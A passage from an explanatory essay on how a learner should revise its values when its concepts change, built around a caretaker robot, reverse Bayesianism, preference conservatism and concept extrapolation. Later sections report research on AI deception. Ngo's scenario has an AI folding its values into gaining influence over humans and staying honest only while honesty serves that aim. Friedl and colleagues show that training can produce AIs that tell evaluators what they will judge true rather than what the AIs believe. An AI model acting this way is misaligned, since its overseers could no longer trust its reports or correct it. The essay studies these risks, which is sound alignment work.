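Neither of them says which observations "good" would be a natural latent of, so the theorem can't settle their argument. One candidate is the moral judgements that two unconnected societies make about the same acts. If either society's judgements were enough to identify some common factor, and that factor explained all the agreement between them, it would be a natural latent, and any learner that modelled both societies well could recover it. But it would contain everything the two societies share, including their mistakes. If both thought that strangers matter less than relatives, the natural latent would include that belief.

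## How should a learner value possibilities it had never considered?

Under De Blanc's translation map, a newly discovered possibility can never have a higher value than the best old state or a lower value than the worst. But a newly discovered disease might be worse than any risk the learner already knew about.

Awareness growth means coming to consider states or outcomes that were missing from one's earlier model. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) illustrates two forms of it with a person deciding whether to go to the cinema. The person knows that the film will be in French or German and assumes that it will be a thriller or a comedy. If they realize that the film could be a drama, they add a wholly new possibility, which is called expansion. If they realize that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, they split each old possibility in two, which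 is called refinement.

### Keeping the old proportions

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that new possibilities should take their probability from the old ones in proportion. For any two old possibilities *A* and *B*, with *P* for the old probabilities and *P*⁺ for the new ones,

*P*⁺(*A*) / *P*⁺(*B*) = *P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)

Suppose the caretaker hears something moving behind a hedge and can think of three explanations. Then it learns that hedgehogs exist, and gives a probability of 0.2 to the explanation that it is hearing one.

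| What is behind the hedge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Cat | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Hedgehog | – | 0.20 |

A dog is still two and a half times as likely as a vacuum cleaner. If the caretaker later ruled out a hedgehog, ordinary Bayesian updating would restore the probabilities in the first column. Awareness growth reverses that update, which is why the rule is called reverse Bayesianism.

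In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies which consequence each available action would have. Two actions and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, five of them wholly new. Discovering a third action instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. The rule covers both cases. When a state splits, the combined probability of its parts keeps the state's old proportion to the rest.

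The rule doesn't determine how likely the hedgehog is. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine a learner's first probabilities either. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) shows that some much older formulas can supply the missing probability without breaking the rule. The oldest, which De Morgan published in 1838, gives something new a probability of 1/(*T* + 1) after *T* observations. If the caretaker has seen six beetles and four dogs, the next animal is a beetle with probability 6/11, a dog with probability 4/11 and something new with probability 1/11. If a hedgehog turns up, the probabilities for beetles and dogs become 6/12 and 4/12, so their ratio is still three to two.

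### Keeping the old preferences

Karni and Vierø also make an assumption about values, which they call invariant risk preferences. If two lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) offer only prizes from the learner's old model, the learner must rank them as it did before. For example, a caretaker that preferred saving one dog for certain to a 40 per cent chance of saving two must still have that preference after learning about hedgehogs. As a result, the new utility function can give every old outcome the same number as before.

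This is a minimal-change principle for values. The learner keeps every preference about risks that it could already state, and adds only preferences that involve the new possibility. AGM's vacuity postulate does the same for beliefs when new information doesn't conflict with them, and Hansson's operation of adding an alternative has a similar purpose for rankings. The learner's behaviour can still change a great deal. In Karni and Vierø's example, syphilis gave Europeans a new possible consequence of sex, and so a reason to reconsider what they did, even if they ranked the old consequences as before.

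The theory allows the new outcome itself to have any utility and does not specify which one the learner should assign. If the caretaker is indifferent between saving a hedgehog and taking a 60 per cent chance of saving a dog (and otherwise saving nothing), a hedgehog is worth 0.6 of a dog. If it is instead indifferent between saving a dog and taking a 50 per cent chance of saving a hedgehog, a hedgehog is worth two dogs.

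It is less clear why old preferences should stay the same. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, mostly take a person's basic values as given, but they ask whether preferences between certain outcomes could rationally change as awareness grows. They defend a narrower principle, that you shouldn't expect greater awareness alone to reverse your preference between two actions. Someone who violates this principle might prefer going to the beach but expect to prefer staying at home once they have thought of more kinds of weather. They should be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home, and would therefore be paying to act on a poorer understanding of their situation.

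This principle restricts what people expect of themselves, and Steele and Stefánsson exempt experiences that transform someone's fundamental values. The caretaker can't use the principle to decide what to do about a discovery if it never predicted how that discovery would affect its preferences.

### Discoveries that should change the odds

Steele and Stefánsson argue that even the rule for probabilities does not hold in general. In one of their examples, your partner says she has to work late, but then you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair, not just good friends. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to friendship.

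With made-up numbers, suppose you had thought an affair four times as likely as friendship, 0.8 to 0.2. You now give the party a probability of 0.5 and scale down the rest in proportion, so an affair falls to 0.4 and friendship without a party to 0.1. But planning a party is something good friends do, so its probability counts towards friendship, which at 0.6 is now more likely than an affair. The old four-to-one ratio holds only between an affair and friendship without a party. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may be sound within models like Karni and Vierø's, where new states are always incompatible with old ones, but they object to treating it as a general requirement of rationality.

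Their cinema example is harder to accommodate, because every old possibility splits. The filmgoer realises that the dialogue could be easy or hard, and thinks the cinema's simple-minded owner would choose something easy. The filmgoer associates easy dialogue with thrillers, and so becomes more confident that the film is a thriller. A defender of the rule could say that the filmgoer already knew about the owner and is only correcting sloppy reasoning. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the filmgoer couldn't make the inference without the idea of difficult dialogue. A defender could also divide the change into two steps, in which awareness grows first and ordinary learning then changes the ratios. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing prompts the second step.

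*Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* (Mahtani, 2021) gives two cases that have the same structure but seem to need different answers. In one, you are staying at a flat that Bob rents from a live-in landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You assume the singer is Bob or the landlord, until it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. In the other, you are about to see a coin toss and believe the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This section uses a probability of 0.2 for the new possibility in both cases, purely for illustration.

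| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | – | 0.2 |
| The coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | – | 0.2 |

The probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but the probability of tails stays at 0.5. Since the two started out equal, your old probabilities can't explain why only one changed. Mahtani thinks that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never consciously occurred to them. For example, if you were visiting what looks like communal accommodation for the first time, finding another tenant would hardly surprise you, but it would astonish a close friend who had often stayed in the flat.

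The caretaker has a similar problem with values. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equivalent until you thought of another tenant, just as "alive" and "moves by itself" were equivalent for the caretaker until it learned biology. Telling it to keep its old valuations doesn't help, because they conflict for an oak, which is alive (previously worth 1) but doesn't move by itself (previously worth 0).

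### Repairing the rule

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) generalises the rule to cases where a learner becomes aware of something and receives evidence about it at the same time. The learner first spreads its old probabilities over the finer possibilities, then updates on the evidence as usual.

In his example, a patient has disease A with probability 1/2, and B or C with probability 1/4 each. The doctor reports that C comes in two variants and that tests have ruled out the second. If the patient divides C's probability equally between the variants, each gets 1/8. Removing the second variant and rescaling gives 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. A is still twice as likely as B, but B is now twice as likely as C, though they were equally likely before. In general, the ratio between two old possibilities can change only if the evidence rules out part of one of them, and a possibility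 that loses nothing can't become less likely relative to one that loses something.

This version allows more freedom when a discovery affects every old possibility. If the filmgoer learned for certain that the dialogue was easy, part of every old possibility would be ruled out, and Piermont's rule would require only that whatever had been impossible stayed impossible. But Steele and Stefánsson's filmgoer only thinks easy dialogue more likely. That rules nothing out, so the rule still forbids the filmgoer to become more confident that the film is a thriller.

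Other economists restrict the rule in similar ways. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) let a discovery eliminate some of the old states. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, study a buyer who doesn't know how high a contractor's costs could be. The contractor can point out that higher costs are possible, but doing so may reveal something about its own costs. The buyer therefore keeps the old ratios only among the cost levels that the disclosure doesn't rule out.

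In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) responds to Mahtani by arguing that a theory should first specify how the set of possibilities changes, and only then how to extend beliefs to the new set. This seems right. If the coin case splits "tails" and the singing case adds a new person, keeping the old proportions gives the sensible answer in both. But a learner needs more than its old probabilities to determine which kind of change has happened.

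### When an outcome splits

In Karni and Vierø's model, refinement splits states but not outcomes, so a learner never has to replace an old outcome's utility with separate utilities for finer outcomes. The caretaker has to do this because "a self-moving thing is saved" turns out to cover both animals and machines.

Bradley, whose update rule appeared earlier, holds that finding a prospect too coarse is not in itself a reason to change one's attitude to it. His theory also makes the value of a prospect the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a self-moving thing was worth 1, and is an animal with probability 0.9 and a machine with probability 0.1. If *u*₁ is the value of saving an animal and *u*₂ the value of saving a machine, then

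0.9*u*₁ + 0.1*u*₂ = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it.

| Animal (*u*₁) | Machine (*u*₂) | What the caretaker cares about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Both equally |
| 1.11 | 0 | Animals only |
| 0 | 10 | Machines only |
| 1.2 | −0.8 | Saving animals and getting rid of machines |

All four caretakers would value a sealed crate containing an unknown self-moving thing at 1, as they did before the biology lesson, but they would disagree once somebody opened it.

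The constraint also has the strange effect of making an animal's value, relative to everything else the caretaker values, depend on the number of self-moving machines. If half of all self-moving things were machines, a caretaker that cared about animals but not machines would have to value each animal at 2 instead of 1.11.

Plants are a harder case. The caretaker gave a utility of 0 to anything that doesn't move by itself. Suppose 40 per cent of these things are plants and the rest are stones, chairs and so on. If the caretaker now values each plant at 1, it can keep the average at 0 only by valuing each of the other things at −0.67, so it would have to prefer destroying a stone to preserving it. It would do better to give up the old average. Bradley's principle permits this because the caretaker has learned that plants are alive, not just that its categories were coarse.

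### Choosing a pair

One option is to give each part the value of the whole, so that animals and machines are both worth 1. This is the only pair of values that satisfies the constraint whatever the probabilities are, and it creates no new distinction in value. But it assumes that the difference between an animal and a machine doesn't matter, when the caretaker is trying to work out whether it does.

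One new comparison would also be enough. If the caretaker decides that an animal matters twice as much as a machine, the equation gives about 1.05 for an animal and 0.53 for a machine. An outcome that splits into ten parts would need nine such comparisons. The theories of what the old goal was about can supply some of them. For example, if the goal was always about animals, a machine is worth 0 and an animal 1.11.

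To apply Mahtani's idea, we could look at the caretaker's earlier dispositions. Perhaps the caretaker always hurried to an injured dog but took its time over a jammed vacuum cleaner, although it had no words for the difference. Mahtani applies the idea to beliefs. Extending it to values is speculative, since the caretaker may have hurried only because dogs are easier to injure.

### Where do states and outcomes come from?

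So far, the caretaker has had a list of outcomes and needed numbers for them. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, start without such a list. They point out that real choices don't come with states and outcomes specified. People choose between things like "buy 100 shares of IBM" and "if the broker recommends IBM, buy it, and otherwise buy Google". Blume and colleagues treat these choices as short programs built from simple actions and yes-or-no tests. They prove that if someone's preferences among programs meet certain conditions, a theorist can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that represent those preferences, which makes the states and outcomes as subjective as the probabilities and utilities.

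Blume and colleagues treat "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" as separate tests, equivalent for a particular person only if that person's theory of the world connects them. This lets them represent people who respond differently to two descriptions of the same facts. In an experiment they discuss, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18 per cent preferred radiation when the statistics gave the number of patients who survived, and 44 per cent did when the same statistics gave the number who died.

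The caretaker's old theory connected "alive" with "moves by itself", so "if it is alive, rescue it" and "if it moves by itself, rescue it" were equivalent programs. Once the caretaker learns from biology that the two properties can occur separately, the programs differ and it has to form a preference between them. On this view, its old utility function summarized its old preferences, so there is no reason to expect the function to contain the new preference.

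The caretaker also doesn't need to settle on one pair of numbers straight away. Blume and colleagues allow preferences to be incomplete, and represent someone who is unsure of their tastes with a set of utility functions. The caretaker could keep every pair that satisfies the averaging constraint and act only on comparisons that hold for all of them. If it is sure that machines don't have negative value, and that an animal matters at least as much as a machine, then an animal is worth between 1 and 1.11 and a machine between 0 and 1. It can then save one dog before one vacuum cleaner, since no pair in the set gives the vacuum cleaner a higher value, but it still can't say whether to save one dog or two vacuum cleaners.

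## Should values change as little as possible?

Karni and Vierø's learner keeps every old preference about risk when it discovers something new. Hansson's learner accepts a new preference and then keeps as many of its old ones as it can. Both follow preference conservatism, the principle of keeping each preference unless there is a reason to drop it. Once a value concept has changed, though, it can be hard to say what keeping the old preference would involve.

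Grüne-Yanoff states the principle more exactly. If someone prefers *A* to *B*, and this is consistent with their other preferences, they are justified in keeping the preference until better reasons defeat it. Equally good reasons also defeat it, but only if dropping it is consistent with the person's other preferences.

The rule about equally good reasons matters for the caretaker, which has always preferred saving a vacuum cleaner to saving an oak. Suppose it thinks its reason for this preference (the vacuum cleaner moves, and movement may have been what mattered) is exactly as good as its reason against it (the oak is alive). The preference is then defeated, and conservatism doesn't help the caretaker replace it.

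### Three arguments for keeping a preference

Grüne-Yanoff's first argument is that revision takes effort. The learner has to work out what else must change, and carrying out the change often takes even more effort. People who decide to give up an addiction, for example, may find that it still influences what they do. This argument partly applies when concepts change. Adults who know biology still hesitate over whether plants are alive, so a person who switched to "protect what metabolises" should expect to make mistakes for years. But keeping the old preference also takes effort, because the learner must maintain a concept it no longer uses for anything else and sort every new thing under both the old concept and the new one. And if the learner is a program that someone can edit, giving up a habit may take almost no effort.

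The second argument is that preferences store past reasoning. A family might avoid the berries from a certain hedge long after everyone has forgotten the child who fell ill. If the caretaker originally chose to protect moving things because they can be hurt, its preference is still a good guide to how to treat dogs. It is a poor guide to how to treat vacuum cleaners, which the caretaker included only because they move, and its indifference to oaks doesn't reflect any reasoning about oaks. This seems the best of the three arguments, but it supports keeping only the judgements the caretaker once thought about, not everything its old concept implied. It is also a reason to keep a record of the old concept after revising it, in case the forgotten reason is rediscovered.

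Third, stable preferences are part of a person's identity, and they make long-range planning possible. A caretaker that is halfway through building an animal shelter would waste its work if it stopped caring about animals. But keeping the wording of a goal doesn't keep the plans stable. If the caretaker keeps the goal "protect living things" but adopts the biologists' meaning, its plans change suddenly. The argument from identity applies most clearly to people, who often care about remaining who they are. A designed caretaker might not, although its owner would probably like it to be predictable.

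### Least change, but of what?

A learner that wants to change its values as little as possible has to decide how to measure change. Grüne-Yanoff's measures can give different results even for simple rankings. If a diner ranking four restaurants swaps their first and third choices, the change is among the smallest possible by the total size of the rating changes, but not by the number of comparisons reversed or restaurants re-rated. He prefers to count comparisons because he thinks they best reflect the burden of revision.

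A change of concepts gives the learner more things to count. Suppose the caretaker looks after a house with 10 animals, 50 plants and 2 robot vacuum cleaners. The vacuum cleaners need rescuing 300 times a year, while the plants are watered automatically and need help only once. The caretaker now accepts that a plant matters at least as much as a machine, so it can't keep its old goal. If animals still count, and plants and machines each count either fully or not at all, three goals remain.

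| What the new goal protects | Things whose status changes | Rescues affected per year | Change to the words "protect living things" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 2 | 300 | Add "that move by themselves" |
| Animals and plants | 52 | 301 | None |
| Animals, plants and machines | 50 | 1 | Add "and self-moving machines" |

Each goal is the smallest change by one of the three measures, and the arguments for conservatism support different measures. Planning and the effort of changing habits are reasons to count changes in behaviour, while stored reasoning is a reason to count changes in judgements about particular things. Counting changes in behaviour also makes the answer depend on accidental circumstances. If the watering system broke and the plants needed help 400 times a year, protecting only animals would become the smallest change in behaviour as well.

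### Judging everything by the old concepts

A stricter conservative would let the learner's predictive model improve but always judge outcomes by the old concepts. Unlike the diamond maker that could only consider classical atoms, this learner could adopt quantum physics, but it would have to describe each plan's result in its original concepts before judging it.

The best argument for changing values as little as possible is that it stops small errors from accumulating, as they can when a learner rewrites its goal each time its model changes. If each of ten translations preserved 95 per cent of the goal and the losses never overlapped or cancelled out, the last version would retain about 60 per cent of the original. A learner anchored to its original goal always translates directly back to it, although that translation has to cover a larger gap each time.

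The objection is that the old concepts may miss something important. Suppose the caretaker learns about bacteria. Its old concepts don't distinguish a healthy dog from an infected one as long as both are running about. A defender of minimal change can reply that the infection matters because of its effects. The better model predicts that the infected dog will eventually stop moving, which the old concepts do cover, so the caretaker has a reason to treat it now.

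This reply works for hidden causes of things the learner already cares about, but not for the oak, whose death changes nothing that the old concepts can describe. An anchored caretaker also wouldn't object if someone replaced the dog with a machine that moved the same way. The defender can say that the caretaker has lost nothing of value by its own standards, but that assumes the goal was always about movement.

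The Alignment Forum's *Ontological Crisis* page warns that an advanced AI that kept using its old goals after its world model changed could, in the worst case, threaten humanity's survival. It also says that an AI that re-evaluated its goals might behave in very unfriendly ways, so the warning isn't a reason to prefer either policy.

Abram Demski's *Weak to strong generalization* (2025) suggests a way to give the old concepts limited authority. In weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns from examples labelled by a weaker one. The stronger model often does better than its teacher, much as a student can learn from a textbook full of typos because the typos don't match anything the student finds plausible. But with unlimited examples, a strong enough student will eventually learn the typos too. Demski therefore proposes that each judgement from the weaker model should only shift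 the odds, and that the shifts should shrink so that their total effect is bounded.

Suppose the caretaker starts with even odds on whether its goal was about movement or metabolism. It then applies its old concept to one machine after another and gets the answer "protect it" each time. If every answer doubled the odds in favour of movement, ten answers would raise them to 1,024 to 1, even though all ten came from the same concept. If the first answer multiplied the odds by 2, the second by √2, the third by the fourth root of 2 and so on, the odds would never exceed 4 to 1.

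The caretaker would still have to decide where to put the ceiling. Demski says that the formal details are unfinished and that the idea gives no extra reason to hope for generalisation to unfamiliar conditions, where value concepts cause the most trouble. The idea also assumes that there is a fact to discover about what the old goal meant, and there may be no such fact if Field is right.

### Making values simpler

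A learner could instead look for a simpler value that explains its old ones. *Value systematization* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes this as a process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare, much as general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case. The agent has to balance simplicity against keeping its existing values, and Ngo thinks the people who adopt utilitarianism are mainly those who care far more about simplicity.

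The best argument for simplifying is that old values often don't settle what to do. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may have no way to choose between them when they conflict, and no clear idea of what counts as a lie. A broader value can settle such questions. The caretaker might adopt "protect whatever keeps itself going", which covers dogs and oaks and excludes a vacuum cleaner that depends on its owner for electricity, but unfortunately also seems to cover forest fires.

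Ngo thinks AI systems are likely to simplify their values because training already pushes neural networks towards simple solutions that generalise well. Developers often strengthen this tendency on purpose. If they also reward an AI for describing its intentions accurately before it acts, the AI may come to favour intentions it can explain quickly.

Ngo regards this as dangerous because the values an AI first learns will probably mix good ones, such as honesty, with habits that people reward by mistake, such as appearing more trustworthy than it is. He expects the good values to prevent extreme misbehaviour at first. But an AI that likes forming emotional connections and appearing trustworthy might combine these into "gaining influence over humans". It could then stay honest only because honesty helps it gain influence, so its behaviour might not change until lying became more useful. Ngo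 compares this to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning.

Ngo also gives reasons for doubt. Large neural networks have less need than human brains to economise, so AI systems might be more conservative than people. Training can also make values narrower, for example by turning a desire for resources into a desire for money. He agrees that the whole account is very speculative.

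The strongest objection, from a commenter on the essay, is that an agent that values *X*, *Y* and *Z* has no reason to start caring about *W* instead, even if *W* is a simple principle that generates all three. The agent can use *W* as a shortcut and check the results against *X*, *Y* and *Z*. Similarly, someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute has no reason to want something else after learning what the whole machine does.

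Ngo replies that the original value was never fully defined. If the gear constantly repairs itself with new atoms, it may become unclear whether it is still the same gear, and the person may decide they care about whichever gear drives the piston. The commenter answers that this person has learned more about what they already valued, and adds that having no values would be simplest. Ngo seems right that the gaps need filling, but a simpler value is only one way to fill them. Another commenter points out that people can add an exception for each conflict, as chess experts do when they refine their rules. The caretaker could add oaks to its list without a theory of what oaks and dogs have in common.

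Some recent evidence supports part of Ngo's worry. Qureshi (2026) summarises an interview about emergent misalignment with Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI. Training a well-behaved model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, and stronger models are more vulnerable. This shows that narrow training can change broad values, but not that a model merged several values into a simpler one.

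In his debate with Alfour, davidad draws a much more hopeful conclusion from recent language models. He originally believed that an AI superhuman in every cognitive domain would also be superhuman at morality. He then took the game-playing program AlphaZero as strong evidence that strategic ability can grow without moral ability, but he now says that recent language models fit his original belief better. If that belief is right, broader values might also be better.

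### Keeping several meanings in play

Armstrong's approach avoids choosing too early between the old definition and the simplest replacement. He uses "model splintering" for what happens when features that used to occur together stop occurring together, so that a label no longer fits well. Franklin and colleagues argue that every concept outside mathematics can splinter. For example, a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images was actually detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition, so it was no use for diagnosing untreated patients.

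Armstrong's response is concept extrapolation. The learner notices that features that used to occur together no longer do, keeps several extensions of the concept that fit the old cases, and then either acts cautiously or asks which extension people want.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this on a video game in which an agent must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent often ran past the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

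Their alternative, called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), explored 50 levels of the new kind without receiving rewards. It compared these with its training levels and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. Another version showed a person a typical picture of success under each goal, and the person chose the right one. The agent then practised in the new levels, using the chosen goal as its reward.

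| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, choosing jumps at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did only slightly better than one that knew nothing about coins. A single human choice helped considerably, and the ACE agent would turn back for a coin it had passed. But ACE, unlike the standard agent, had experience of the new levels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of having the right goal. The game also had only two obvious candidate goals, and the person choosing already knew which was correct.

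Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, extended the method to classifying images and text. They train two classifiers to agree on the labelled examples, and to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. The user sets the minimum share of unlabelled examples on which the classifiers should disagree. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and a minimum of 10 per cent, the simplest version picks 50 examples for the first classifier to accept and the second to reject, and 50 for the reverse.

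Daniels and colleagues tested this on six datasets, varying the true rate of disagreement from 10 to 100 per cent. With the minimum set at 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was 10 per cent but did worse as the rate rose. With the minimum at 50 per cent, it did best when the true rate was 50 per cent or higher and poorly when it was lower. DivDis, a similar method from Lee and colleagues' *Diversify and Disambiguate*, worked best when the true rate was 50 per cent. ACE also did about as well as existing methods at detecting tampering with the measurements used to check an AI, without using the suspect measurements.

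The candidates such a method finds can therefore depend on which new cases it encounters. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* likewise found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data. A caretaker in a desert might meet so few plants that it never noticed that some living things don't move.

Acting cautiously is also harder when the candidate goals conflict. In the video game, an agent can often pursue both the coin and the right-hand wall. In the flood, the caretaker can't save both groups, and it must decide how much weight each goal deserves before it can average them.

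Another option is to train the learner in situations where the goals require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way to do this without knowing the wrong goal in advance, but the method needs a reliable reward for the right goal in those situations. Nobody can give the caretaker such a reward before deciding whether oaks count, so the caretaker has to ask.

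### When the overseer lacks the concept

The person who chose between the two pictures already knew what a coin was, but the caretaker's owner might still think, as the caretaker once did, that living things are the ones that move. If the caretaker then asked whether to protect the oak, the owner would say no because it stands still, and the caretaker would learn only what its old concept already implied.

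The caretaker could explain what it has learned before asking. The owner would then need to trust its account of things they can't check. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows why training may not produce that kind of honesty.

In their model, developers reward an AI for answers that an evaluator judges to be true. The AI could report what it believes, or it could say whatever the evaluator would judge true. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a capable and well-informed AI earns the same reward either way. For example, an AI trained to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels might have learned to recognise working code, or to predict what the engineer would say. Its answers would reveal which it had learned only when the code had a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

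Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that doesn't distinguish between equally capable agents may produce the second kind of AI if the evaluator will make mistakes in some situation outside training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn their pattern, every fully capable agent will be of the second kind, because predicting the mistakes earns more reward.

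The first result is only that dishonesty is possible. It doesn't rule out methods that favour honest agents by examining an AI's internal workings. But Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI describe the world with the same variables. The caretaker and its owner don't, so even an honest caretaker would have to find words for a distinction that its owner has never made, a problem the paper leaves open.

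One possible reply is to interpret the owner's answers in light of what the owner believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling an evaluator's beliefs about an AI's behaviour to make better use of their feedback. A caretaker that did the same with the owner's beliefs about oaks would treat "leave the oak" as the answer of someone who thinks oaks are lifeless. It could then try to work out what the owner would want if they knew more, but it would have to guess which parts of the answer came from the owner's values and which from their beliefs about biology.

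The caretaker could also teach its owner biology and ask again later, keeping the oak alive in the meantime. If there is time, this seems better than guessing. But the choice of lessons could affect the answer. An owner who first learns how trees heal their wounds may want to save the oak, while one who starts with mould and bacteria may decide that being alive isn't worth much. The owner could ask for examples that support the opposite view, but they would need to know some biology already to realise that such examples exist.
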